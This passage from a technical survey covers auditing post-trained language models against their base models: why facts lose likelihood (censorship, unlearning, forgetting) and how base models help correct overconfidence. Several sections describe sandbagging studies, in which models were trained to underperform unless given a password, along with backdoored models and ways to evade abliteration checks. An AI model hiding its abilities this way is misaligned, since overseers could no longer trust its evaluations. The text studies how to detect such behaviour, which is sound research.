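Before post-training, the fact and the control scored almost the same. Post-training made the control slightly more likely and the fact much less likely, a relative drop of 3.2 nats per token. On average, each token of the fact became about 25 times less likely relative to the control.

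Scoring each token separately narrows the explanation further. Suppose the statement has 20 tokens, so the fact's total drop is 62 nats. If the post-trained model refuses so reliably that the statement's first token has a one-in-a-million chance, that token can lose at most 13.8 nats, or 0.69 per token averaged over the statement. A refusal at the start can't account for the other 48 nats. They must come from later tokens, perhaps from a name or date to which the model now gives a low probability even after the beginning of the sentence.

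If the log-likelihood of the false alternative rose from −2.0 to −1.2 while that of the true statement fell, post-training probably taught the model the false alternative as a substitute. If both fell, the model is more likely to be avoiding the whole subject.

### Six causes of a drop

A drop that remains after the control can still have several causes. Each of the six causes below should in principle produce the pattern listed with it, but no study has tested all six against one another.

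| Cause | Expected pattern | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The drop is at the start of the answer and grows as the request sounds more harmful | Vary how harmful the request sounds |
| Political censorship | True statements on a topic fall however the question is put, and an official version may rise | Vary the country, the language and the tone |
| Deliberate unlearning | True and false statements on one subject fall, with or without the chat template | Compare the weights with the checkpoint from before unlearning, and measure how fast the model relearns |
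| Forgetting | Moderate drops on many subjects that the training did not cover | Score equally obscure facts that nobody would want to suppress |
| Change of style | Controls in the same style fall as well | Score a paraphrase in the assistant's usual style |
| Deliberate underperformance | Correct solutions fall on tests but not on the same tasks in ordinary work | Train the model and its reference on one correct example and compare the gains |

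None of these tests reveals whether the model in any sense believed the suppressed statement, which is a question for the honesty checks.

### Refusal training and political censorship

Political censorship and safety training can both produce a polite refusal, but they respond differently to the tone of a question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, varied the topic and intensity of prompts. Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, and they refused however the question was framed. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the prompts became more intense, as one would expect from safety training. An auditor can copy this design by asking about each topic at several levels of intensity.

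Suppression can also depend on the language of the question. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when Frank asked the same questions in Chinese, so an audit in English alone would have missed this behaviour.

An auditor needs two models that share the same starting weights to attribute such a pattern to a particular round of training. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics that Llama 3.3 70B refuses to discuss with those of two models fine-tuned from it for reasoning. In a test with 36 topics, the paper's search method found 31 within 1,000 prompts. The forbidden topics of DeepSeek's version differed substantially from Llama's and fitted a pattern of political censorship. DeepSeek's fine-tuning is the natural explanation, since its version started from Llama's weights.

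The second descendant, from the company Perplexity, seemed free of this censorship, but a compressed copy gave refusals in line with Chinese government positions. An auditor who compresses a model to save memory may therefore measure suppression that the full model doesn't show.

Comparing two related models can mislead if the test prompts were selected using one model's behaviour. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored significantly fewer of them. This doesn't establish that R1's additional training made the censorship worse, because the test included only prompts that R1 had censored. A model that censored just as often overall, but on slightly different prompts, would also have censored fewer of these. A fair comparison would use prompts chosen without reference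 to either model.

### Evidence that censored models keep the knowledge

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from the Chinese developer Qwen on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not reliably express it.

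To measure how much the models retained, the researchers generated 960 questions, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and tested models on 90 of these. They compiled more than 1,500 true facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 per cent of the facts. After fine-tuning that encouraged honesty in general without covering the censored subjects, it revealed 73 per cent.

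The fine-tuning data couldn't have taught the model these facts, so most of what the model had left out must already have been in its weights. It is less clear that training for honesty specifically caused the improvement, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any such training may partly undo the censorship. Their main results don't include a comparison with the Qwen base models, so it is unclear at which stage of training the gap between the model's knowledge and its answers appeared. The percentages come from questions selected for bad answers, so they are not general rates of censorship.

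A reasoning model's own output may show what its answers leave out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive terms in the reasoning that were missing from the answers. An auditor should therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately, since a fact can remain likely in the reasoning but become unlikely in the answer.

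Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for suppression without preparing any true statements. They fine-tuned a publicly available reference model until its activations matched the audited model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they measured how much the two models still differed on 518 groups of ten prompts each. The reference model doesn't learn to copy a hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger, so the difference should be large on prompts related to that behaviour.

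On politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5-7B differed from its reference by 5.0 standard deviations more than on ordinary prompts. DeepSeek-7B differed by only 0.85 more, which is too little to stand out. Eight models with deliberate backdoors scored between 7 and 205 on the same measure. In a control comparison between a base and a chat version of Llama 2, the China questions did not stand out, so chat training does not always produce the effect seen in Qwen. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that this kind of comparison can't distinguish behaviour that a developer installed on purpose from any other effect of post-training.

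*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports one internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in each of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and tests its effect on 30 neutral questions. An auditor could investigate such a feature further, but can't attribute it to post-training from this study alone, because the study compares models with different architectures.

The suppressed behaviour can also be refusal, when someone strips the safeguards from an open model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a check for this and notes that a forged reference model defeats it.

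### A base model can share the bias

All of this treats the base model as the one that will state the fact. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested that assumption with 31 true statements on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Each competed with false alternatives that followed the official line. The margin is the true statement's log-likelihood minus that of the best-scoring alternative, so a positive value means that the model prefers the truth. Sanchez reports these results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

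| Wording | Statements | Truth preferred | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 | −6.18 |

The base model assigned the truth a higher likelihood on 14 of the 31. A search that relied on the base model would have placed most of the other 17 in the uninformative fourth case, and an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the developer had suppressed nothing.

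The table has simpler explanations than Sanchez's, which is that the model has learned the facts but suppresses them as the wording gets harsher. The statements at different levels differ in content as well as harshness. The neutral one about Tiananmen is that the government used military force against protesters, and the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The margins also compare totals rather than per-token averages, which puts a long true statement at a disadvantage. And a true statement has to score higher than every false one, so a model with no preference between the truth and three alternatives would rank the truth first only a quarter of the time.

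The paper then trains a small add-on network that corrects the ranking. I put little weight on that part because it says the uncorrected models passed 6.5 per cent of statements, which doesn't fit the 45 per cent in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

Pretraining data can bias a base model more directly. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that an open model gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders after further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. If a developer's pretraining data already contains much of this material, the favourable statement will be likely under both the base and post-trained models, and the log-ratio will be close to zero. Scoring the same statements under a base model from another country is a useful check, though it has the usual limits of an unrelated reference.

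### Unlearning

In deliberate unlearning, developers train a model to lose a body of knowledge while keeping the rest. The auditor needs the checkpoint from just before this step. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show how much the difference between the two sets of weights can reveal:

1. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones, for two matrices in each layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in which a matrix has changed, and keep the top 20 for each matrix.
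3. Run ordinary conversations through the later model and record how closely its activations align with each direction.
4. Flag any new text whose alignment falls outside the range recorded so far.

They tried this on three published models. The table shows the share of completions on the erased subject that the method flagged. The method also flagged at most 1.79 per cent of ordinary conversations.

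| Erased subject | Completions flagged |
|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.00% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% |
| Harmful content | 95.42% |

The best figure, 95.42 per cent, comes from a model trained to disrupt harmful answers in general, which is closer to refusal training than to removing particular facts. For hazardous knowledge, where an auditor would most want the method to work, it missed nearly two-thirds.

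To discover what the developers erased, rather than only flag a text, Zhong and Raghunathan took a mixture of everyday conversations and read those with the most extreme alignments. For the first model, many of these were about Harry Potter, so an auditor who knew nothing about the training could have guessed the erased subject. This method works only if some of the conversations touch on that subject.

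A model may retain knowledge even if it assigns that knowledge a lower likelihood. In the second model, Zhong and Raghunathan restored 76.92 per cent of the original performance on a test of hazardous biology, but only 38.61 per cent on the cybersecurity test. The biology training had mostly hidden the knowledge. Recovery worked least well on the Harry Potter model, and they suggest that its training had edited the knowledge more deeply.

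The way a model fails can also indicate how its knowledge was suppressed. The second and third models produced nonsense when asked about erased subjects. A model in this state should give low scores to every sensible answer, true or false. Political censorship, by contrast, tends to leave at least one fluent answer likely.

### Forgetting

Ordinary forgetting is the hardest cause to rule out and has the least direct evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by test performance, not by the likelihood of individual facts. There seems to be no study that compares the scores of forgotten facts with those of suppressed ones.

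Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, came across this problem by accident while preparing the competition mentioned earlier, in which auditors had to distinguish models that underperformed deliberately from harmless decoys. Two of the decoys lost around ten percentage points on a set of hacking challenges during fine-tuning unrelated to hacking. Although the organisers knew exactly how they had trained these models, they couldn't rule out that the ability remained and appeared only under certain conditions, so they dropped these two combinations of model and task from the competition.

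An outside auditor is in a weaker position, and the best evidence available to them is how broadly likelihoods fell across topics. If the log-likelihoods of obscure facts about chemistry, football and medieval history all fell by about 3 nats per token after post-training, a similar fall for a politically sensitive fact needs no special explanation.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its true capabilities. The organisers of Taylor and colleagues' competition trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to perform below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on nearly everything. Its training matched the smaller model's full probability distributions, so its errors looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges.

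The auditors first worked from transcripts, prompting and activations, and declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment. Once they could also train the models, they correctly flagged Cedar but lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak. The number of models they judged correctly rose only from one to two.

These results do not show how well a comparison with the original models would have worked, because the rules barred the auditors from trying to identify those models. They could compare only with the 8B model, which the organisers guaranteed to be harmless. This restriction hurt the audit of one decoy, a copy of the 8B model padded with inactive layers to make it look larger. The auditors put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent, although its log-ratio against the 8B model would have been zero on every text, apart from rounding.

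The original 70B model would have given correct solutions a higher likelihood than Cedar did, which would have shown that Cedar had lost performance but not that the loss was deliberate. Training on a single correct demonstration is a more specific test. It restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also sometimes improved harmless ones, so an improvement alone is not proof of sandbagging. If the original model is available, the auditor can train it on the same demonstration. A large gain in the audited model and almost none in the original would suggest that the audited model already had the ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

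Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a sandbagging model, a version of Gemma 2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless given a password. Prompts in multiple-choice format stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. This result is much stronger than the one for censorship and required no generated answers. From this result alone, however, an auditor could conclude only that the model handles multiple-choice questions unusually, which could also follow from heavy training on exams.

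### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The same search applies to solutions of maths or coding problems, where it bears on a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasoning paths of models trained with verifiable rewards all already exist in their base models. They say training makes the successful paths more frequent but also narrows the range of paths, so the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model can.

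Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here are two problems with invented success rates:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
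| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when each model gets one attempt at each problem. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. Problem B belongs to the second of the four cases, although nobody intended to suppress its solution.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this for standard training. The model learns only from attempts that earn a reward, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries and makes 16 attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that all of them fail. The paper argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can get past this barrier, so the disagreement is more about what reinforcement learning could do than about what standard training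 has done. Both sides would accept the same evidence that training has extended a model's abilities: it can solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

The test result depends on how many attempts the auditor samples. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. In 256 attempts it has a 0.26 per cent chance of success, so the problem will almost certainly appear to be beyond it. If post-training raises the rate to one in ten, the model seems to have gained a new ability, although the change could equally be a very large increase in something the base model already did. Softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so whether an ability counts as "present in the base model" depends on the probability threshold the auditor chooses.

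A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

An auditor can supplement sampling by scoring a correct solution from the post-trained model under the base model. If the solution's average likelihood per token is close to that of the base model's own writing, the solution is typical of the text the base model produces. A low score is harder to interpret, because most problems have many correct solutions and the base model may assign a higher likelihood to a different one. Measuring how often the base model solves the problem requires sampling it repeatedly. An auditor who needs to know the most that a developer's models can do therefore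 has reason to test the base model with many attempts, as well as testing the product built from it.

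## Checking confidence against the base model

If a model is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. When the base model is better calibrated than its post-trained successor, an auditor can use the base model's probabilities to detect and correct the successor's overconfidence.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, typically ten groups of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

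ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 200 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15, which some papers write as 15 per cent or 15 points.

A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 125 of 200 answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.625 would have made its ECE zero, but users could not have told the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. The Brier score also depends on how well the confidence separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.261 for the original confidences, 0.234 for a constant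 0.625, and 0.229 for the accurate values of 0.70 and 0.55.

Small samples inflate ECE because chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise it, whichever of the two is higher. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average.

Papers also measure confidence in different ways:

- the probability of the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question
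- the average probability of the tokens in a written answer
- the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning
- P(True), the probability of "True" when someone asks the model whether its own answer is correct
- verbal confidence, a number that the model writes down

A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another, so an ECE means little unless the auditor states which measure it uses.

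### Why next-token training favours calibration

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its preferred answer on a set of two-option questions, but that answer matches the training text only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3, or 0.696 nats. If it lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would be 0.673. Training therefore favours the calibrated value if the network can learn the adjustment.

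Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument for whole texts. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. The training data contain such texts at a rate p(A), and the model writes them at a rate q(A). Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a number s, and rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes:

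L(s) = −p(A) × log s + log(s × q(A) + 1 − q(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this function is q(A) − p(A). If the model writes such texts more often than they occur in the data, a slightly smaller s reduces the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the two rates should therefore be equal, as long as the network can represent the rescaling. This equality is a weaker property than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. It also concerns agreement with the training text, and that text may be false.

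A calibrated model still makes mistakes. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. Calibration only requires that its confidence in these answers be suitably low.

Neither argument accounts for the many ways of wording one answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped answers by meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question, took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 tests on maths, trivia and difficult factual questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with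 a billion parameters or fewer.

In Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. Training can then raise or lower the probability of an answer as a whole. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds these adjustments, but they support the claim with an experiment. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers, and the models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated.

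### What post-training does to confidence

The next-token loss is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities. Many post-training objectives lack this property, including the reward for correct guesses in the earlier coin example. DPO also lacks it, because its loss doesn't depend on how often the preferred response is true.

Test scores can encourage the same behaviour. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error, which is nine points when t is 0.9. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the probability of being right exceeds t.

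The loss of calibration after post-training has been well known since OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's before-and-after charts. More recent studies show which stage of post-training causes the loss. The Llama figures below come from Luo and colleagues, and the OLMo figures come from *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Both sets of figures are expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

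| Model after | Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | OLMo 2 7B, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 25.2 | 21.2 |

Of the stages after supervised fine-tuning, DPO increased the error most in both models. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the DPO version of a Mistral model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. But the first row shows that supervised fine-tuning can leave a large error too, although it uses the same loss as pretraining. This is likely because the loss calibrates the model to the responses in the fine-tuning data, which may have little to do with its accuracy on new questions. Tan and colleagues list other proposed causes, including biased reward models and overlap between fine-tuning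 and pretraining data.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, τ, before the softmax. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the order of the options, so the model's answers stay the same.

If every question in the first example has two options, a τ of 3.5 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.70 and one of 0.60 to 0.53, which reduces the ECE from 0.15 to about 0.01. Normally, an auditor finds τ by minimising the log loss on questions with known answers. The methods below use the base model's probabilities instead, which is useful for questions that only an expert could mark.

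### BaseCal

BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, does not fit a temperature. In its simplest version, BaseCal-ReEval, the post-trained model writes an answer y to a question x. The base model then reads the same text, and the average probability it gives to the answer's T tokens becomes the confidence:

confidence = (1 / T) × Σₜ P_base(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

In the first worked log-ratio, the post-trained model gave the answer's four tokens an average probability of 0.94, and the base model gave them an average of 0.65. BaseCal would lower the confidence accordingly.

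Neither average is the probability of the answer, which was only 0.144 under the base model. A predictable full stop raises the average and an unusual wording lowers it, whether or not the answer is true. The theoretical arguments for calibration apply to the probabilities of answers and texts, so they don't guarantee that an average over tokens will be calibrated. The case for BaseCal depends on its results, which vary a lot between datasets. These are the ECE values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

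| Questions | Raw confidence | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal with linear map | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

BaseCal removes most of the calibration error on TriviaQA, but an average gap of nearly 25 points between confidence and accuracy remains on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Although both datasets consist of short factual questions, success on one is weak evidence that BaseCal will work on the other.

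Larger models gave better results. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.341 to 0.112, and that of the 72B version from 0.209 to 0.044. Across three model families, one of Tan and colleagues' two versions of BaseCal gave the best result among methods that don't use known answers in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Why disagreement breaks a simple alignment

With multiple-choice questions, the auditor can compare the two models' probabilities for the options directly. Luo and colleagues found that choosing the temperature τ to minimize the KL divergence between these probabilities makes the post-trained model underconfident. They traced the underconfidence to the questions on which the two models choose different answers.

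Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.55 and option B 0.45, while the post-trained model gives B 0.95. No positive temperature τ can make the post-trained model prefer A, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the options. The closest it can come to the base model is 0.5 for each option, which requires an infinite τ. Every question of this kind therefore pulls the shared temperature upwards.

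Even if the post-trained model's confidence matched the base model's exactly, an error would remain on questions where the two models choose different answers, because the base model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own choice. Suppose the models disagree on 30 per cent of questions, and on those the base model is right 30 per cent of the time and the post-trained model 60 per cent. If the post-trained model copied the base model's average confidence, it would be underconfident by 30 points on these questions, which would add 9 points to the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy.

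Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits the temperature only on questions for which both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, DACA reduced Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's average ECE from 23.68 to 8.60 per cent. Temperature scaling with known answers reduced it to 9.75 per cent. DACA also did slightly better than that method on two of the other three models in the main comparison.

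This does not mean that the base model is a better guide than the correct answers. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation set with known answers, then averaged the ECE over subjects, so part of the remaining 8 to 10 points may be sampling noise.

Restricting the fit to shared answers also introduces a bias. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. A stronger model might choose the same answer on 55 of those 60, and on 15 of the 40 that the base model gets wrong. Then 55 of the 70 shared answers, or 79 per cent, are right, but DACA still aligns the stronger model's confidence with 0.6.

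The reference can even come from another developer. Luo and colleagues used three small base models to correct GPT-4o on the medical test MedMCQA:

| Reference | ECE of the reference | ECE of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |

A better-calibrated reference gives a better result. Here, the base model only provides a calibrated estimate of how hard the questions are. The comparison doesn't show how OpenAI's post-training changed GPT-4o's confidence, because it doesn't use GPT-4o's own base model.

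For written answers, Luo and colleagues used P(True) to reduce the problem to two options. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 30.96 to 5.24 per cent.

### SupportCal

DACA can discard a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the median rate of disagreement between a post-trained model and its base was 28.9 per cent on MedMCQA and 46.7 per cent on MathQA, a set of maths word problems. When they gradually put the discarded questions back into the fit, the ECE fell until about 40 to 60 per cent of them were included, then rose again. Since disagreements tend to push the temperature up, the initial fall suggests that DACA had left these models somewhat overconfident.

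When the base and post-trained models disagree on a question, SupportCal gives that question a weight between 0 and 1 by multiplying two factors. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice, divided by its probability for its own choice. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the factor is 0.6. The second is the average of the same ratio in one or more other pretrained models. If that average is 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.3. Questions on which the models agree keep a weight of 1. The method then fits one temperature, using the audited model's own base as the target.

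The paper also shows that the best temperature for a single question is finite only if the post-trained model's logits have a higher average when weighted by the base model's probabilities than when weighted equally. This corrects a proposition in the DACA paper, under which the temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below one divided by the number of options. The proposition holds for two options but not always for more. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. The post-trained model chooses the first option, which has a base probability below one third, so the proposition gives an infinite temperature. But the weighted average of the logits is 3.24 and the plain average is 2.33, so the best temperature is finite, at about 2.4.

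The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, for methods that need no known answers. The MedMCQA column covers 12 post-trained models and the MathQA column covers 7.

| Method | Uses a base model | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | No | 31.93 | 26.35 |
| Verbal confidence, one answer | No | 38.26 | 52.24 |
| Verbal confidence, five answers combined | No | 29.65 | 41.28 |
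| CAPE | No | 17.96 | 7.53 |
| DACA | Yes | 6.65 | 7.79 |
| SupportCal | Yes, several | 5.07 | 5.70 |

CAPE presents each question with the options in different orders and combines the results, which reduces any bias toward a particular letter. On MathQA it was slightly better than DACA on average, and on Llama-3-8B its result was 1.83 points, compared with 6.13 for SupportCal. An auditor should therefore include CAPE as a comparison before attributing an improvement to the base model.

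SupportCal's gain over DACA is consistent but often small. On a test of sentiment in tweets, it reduced the average ECE only from 16.59 to 15.06 points, so the models remained badly calibrated. The method picks its additional references from a pool of models of similar size, choosing those that support the post-trained model's answers most strongly. Their support is therefore weaker evidence than that of references chosen in advance. The additional references still made a difference in the cases that the paper prints. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, for example, weighting by the base model alone gave an ECE of 8.43 points, worse than DACA's 6.10, and adding one reference lowered it to 6.08.

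### Dual-Align

Dual-Align compares the two models' internal layers as well as their outputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). They applied the logit lens to every layer to see which answer each layer favoured. When both models gave the same final answer, their layers differed little, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When the answers differed, the divergence between the models jumped at an intermediate layer.

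For each question, the method finds the layer with the largest jump. It records the logit of the model's chosen answer at each layer from there to the last, applies a softmax across those layers, and computes the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the values are spread. It then fits a temperature that brings both the output probabilities and this entropy closer to the base model's, giving the entropy more weight when the jump is larger.

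| ECE on MMLU (points) | Raw | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

These are large improvements over DACA, but the paper's explanation for them is doubtful. It interprets low entropy to mean that the model's answer is set early and its confidence then stays constant, but under the paper's formula, constant logits would produce the highest possible entropy. The evidence for choosing a layer separately for each question is also weak. Starting at a fixed layer three-quarters of the way through Llama gave an ECE of 2.85, almost the same as the full method's 2.87 in the main results, though a separate table lists 2.38 for the full method on the same model and test.

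Another table repeats Gemma's raw error in the row for the 14B Qwen model. An independent replication would help settle how much of the gain is real. Until then, DACA is easier to check and needs only the models' output probabilities.

### Is the calibration lost?

Tan and colleagues used a second version of BaseCal to test whether post-training destroys the information behind good confidence estimates. If it did, only the base model could supply those estimates. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations to the base model's, using the same questions and answers for both. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped activations into token probabilities.

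Averaged over all models and datasets, the map gave an ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.164 for running the whole base model. It also worked on datasets other than the one it was trained on, with almost no loss for Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely remove the calibration information. The activations still contain enough information to approximate the base model's probabilities, but the post-trained model may not use that information when it answers.

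The auditor still needs the base model when using the map, because training the map requires the base model's activations and applying it requires the base model's output layer. Temperature scaling needs neither, since it only adjusts a single number using questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, it reduced Llama's ECE to 0.023, lower than either version of BaseCal. It also reduced the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.170, compared with 0.172 for BaseCal-ReEval. The auditor could therefore correct much of the overconfidence in this test by rescaling the model's confidence, without the base model.

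A fitted temperature transfers less well to new questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and used it on another, Llama's ECE averaged 0.089 higher than when they fitted it on the test dataset. A temperature that suits easy trivia will be too low for questions the model usually gets wrong. The base model is therefore most useful when an auditor has known answers for one kind of question but needs confidence estimates for another.

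Luo and colleagues (DACA) and Tan and colleagues also report that their corrected confidence makes it easier to select reliable answers. Answers above each confidence threshold they tested were more accurate after the correction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lowering every confidence also leaves fewer, more accurate answers above a fixed threshold. A fairer test would compare accuracy on the same number of answers from each method, such as the most confident half.

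### Confidence in words

Chatbot users usually see only the text a model writes, so many evaluations ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to do this with each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the models' expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 49.0 to 84.2 per cent. On multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models had an ECE close to zero. A model's stated confidence on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another.

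Wu and colleagues also warn that ECE can hide rare but extremely confident errors. They propose a score that gives s points for a correct answer at confidence s and s + log(1 − s) points for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 0.5 confidence and 3.62 points at 0.99. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7 per cent right and scored −5.06 on average, which is possible only if it gave wrong answers with confidence very close to 1.

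Asking the model to judge its answer with P(True) gave mixed results in the BaseCal experiments. On TriviaQA, it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.341 to 0.211 but raised Llama's from 0.173 to 0.248. Wu and colleagues got better verbal confidence estimates by asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and by recalibrating those probabilities on questions with known answers.

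A base model has no natural equivalent of verbal confidence because it has not been trained to report on its own answers. The auditor can compare the post-trained model's stated confidence with the base model's probability for the same answer, but should expect some difference even if the post-trained model is well calibrated, because the two numbers measure different things. An inflated number isn't evidence of lying either, since post-training may have taught the model to write high numbers.

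### When the base model is a poor reference

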